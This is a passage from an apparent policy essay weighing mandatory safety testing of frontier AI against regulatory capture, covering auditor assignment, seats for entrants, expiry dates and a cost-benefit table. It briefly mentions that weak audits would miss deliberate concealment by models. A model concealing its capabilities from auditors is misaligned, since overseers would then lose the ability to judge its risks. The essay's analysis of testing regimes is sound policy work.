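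If an official chose the auditor instead of the developer, the official could send the strictest auditors to a company the administration dislikes. Random assignment would prevent this, but it needs several auditors who can do the same job. In January 2026 the organisations that tested frontier models probably had only a few hundred specialists among them, and some concentrated on one subject, such as deception or biological risks. Taking the choice away from developers would also remove the competition that is supposed to keep prices down in regulatory markets and in Ball's scheme.

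Seats for entrants on the committees that write standards would make it harder for incumbents to turn their own methods into the only acceptable ones. But attending takes time, and one full-time representative would be 5% of the workforce at a startup of 20 people and 0.02% at a company of 5,000. Some entrants may also want weak tests because they have skipped safety work, and an entrant that succeeds may start defending the rules that now protect it. Firms that don't exist yet can't take a seat. Thomas would let potential entrants and their investors object during public comment. An agency could also appoint one of its own staff to argue against each proposal, which Moss and Carpenter list among the defences against capture.

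An expiry date addresses a different problem, which is that companies may defend a rule once they have paid to comply with it. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms stopped seeking changes to a federal limit on cotton dust after they had met it. He presumed that the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that ordinary political inertia or public support for the rule could also explain this. An expiry date would at least force legislators to reconsider the rule. A testing law could lapse after four years unless legislators reviewed its effects on competition and then renewed it.

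Ball's scheme has a milder form of expiry, since private bodies would have to renew their licences. Expiry of a whole law has a serious drawback, because opponents could end the law by blocking one vote. If companies lobby for weak rules more often than for burdensome ones, as the evidence so far suggests, expiry would help them. A safer version would keep the law in force but require a vote on the changes the review recommended. The review would also need confidential records of each firm's compliance costs and delays.

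Grace periods, review limits, delayed starts and expiry dates all protect entrants by making the law less demanding, delaying it or ending it sooner. Each is a reasonable concession if the main danger is that incumbents will use the law against rivals. If the main danger is that the industry will escape effective testing, a law with all of these features could largely let it do so. Independent auditors and seats for entrants avoid this trade-off because they can reduce incumbents' control without making the tests easier.

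### When would no mandate be better?

Moss and Carpenter's formula can be used to compare the two positions. R Street can be read as claiming that private ordering makes η high and that capture makes C high. Supporters of mandates think B, the benefit of preventing disasters, is much larger than both.

Suppose six developers each spend $11.4 million a year on compliance, the deliberately expensive case from earlier, for a total of about $68 million. The original RAISE bill was meant to prevent disasters that cost more than $1 billion or killed more than 100 people. The table shows how much the law would have to reduce the yearly chance of a disaster to be worth its cost. The second row assumes the law also drives out an entrant whose competition would have saved customers $500 million a year. For simplicity, the example counts only money and assumes nothing else would reduce the risk.

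| Yearly cost of the mandate | Disaster costing $1 billion | Disaster costing $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $68 million (compliance only) | 6.8 percentage points | 0.07 percentage points |
| $568 million (with a lost entrant) | 57 percentage points | 0.57 percentage points |

If the worst plausible disaster costs about $1 billion, even the compliance costs of the mandate are hard to justify. If it costs $100 billion, the mandate could be worthwhile even if it drove out an entrant, provided the tests reduce the yearly risk by more than about half a percentage point. Neither Salib nor R Street estimates how much tests reduce the risk. If private testing would achieve half the reduction without the mandate, only the other half should count as the mandate's benefit.

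No mandate would be the better choice under any of these conditions:

- **The tests reveal little.** If the required tests would miss the real dangers, as a level 1 audit would miss deliberate concealment, a mandate would add costs and could give the public false confidence.
- **The risks are small, or fall on people who can protect themselves.** A business customer that loses money because of a faulty model can sue, buy insurance or change supplier, so private ordering may handle the problem well enough.
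- **Design can't contain the capture.** This is most likely if officials decide in secret, have wide discretion, and face no court that can overrule them quickly.

If capture is the only problem, lawmakers should consider a lighter requirement before giving up on a mandate. A legislature that doesn't trust officials to approve models can still require developers to test them and publish the results, though someone would still have to decide what counts as an adequate test.

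The argument for a mandate is strongest if a disaster would be large and irreversible and would mostly harm outsiders, and if the tests can find the danger in time to act. Competition can also strengthen the argument. Thomas argues that a developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers, so each company has a reason to spend less time on safety even if all of them would prefer not to. A duty that covers every serious competitor removes that reason, while voluntary certification does so only if the reward for joining outweighs the time lost.

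### Who has to prove what?

Salib argues that opponents who accept the risk should reject a targeted bill only if they can describe a better one and have reason to think Congress will offer it. He also notes that an early law leaves options open, since Congress could later override state rules if they multiplied and conflicted.

This is a fair demand to make of someone who wants a better law, but not of someone who would rather have no law at all. Salib still has to show that his preferred law is better than none. Otherwise, anyone could defend a harmful bill by pointing out that no better bill was available.

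When he wrote in June 2025, no state had a law on catastrophic AI risks, and he expected no federal action soon. California and New York have since passed such laws, and several federal bills are pending, so critics can now point to specific alternatives. Supporters of a new federal bill also have to show that it improves on the state laws it would join or replace, not just that it is better than no law.

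Carpenter and Moss put a different burden on people who allege capture, who must show more than that capture is plausible or that a large company benefits from a rule. A rule that serves the public will usually benefit somebody in the industry too. But this standard suits existing regulations better than proposed ones, because nobody can produce evidence that incumbents have captured an agency that doesn't exist yet. A bad system could also become hard to remove while people wait for proof.

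It seems fairest to ask each side to support its own claims. Supporters of a mandate should show that the risk is serious and that the required tests can detect it. Critics who say the mandate will entrench incumbents should identify the firms it would burden, estimate the cost or delay, and explain why those firms could otherwise compete. If they do, the drafters should change the provision or explain why its safety benefit is worth the harm to competition.

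Supporters should also have to offer stronger evidence the more power they want to give officials. A duty to publish test results needs only modest evidence, because it costs little and legislators can repeal it without much disruption. An approval regime needs much stronger evidence, because one official's mistake or favouritism can keep a competitor out of the market.
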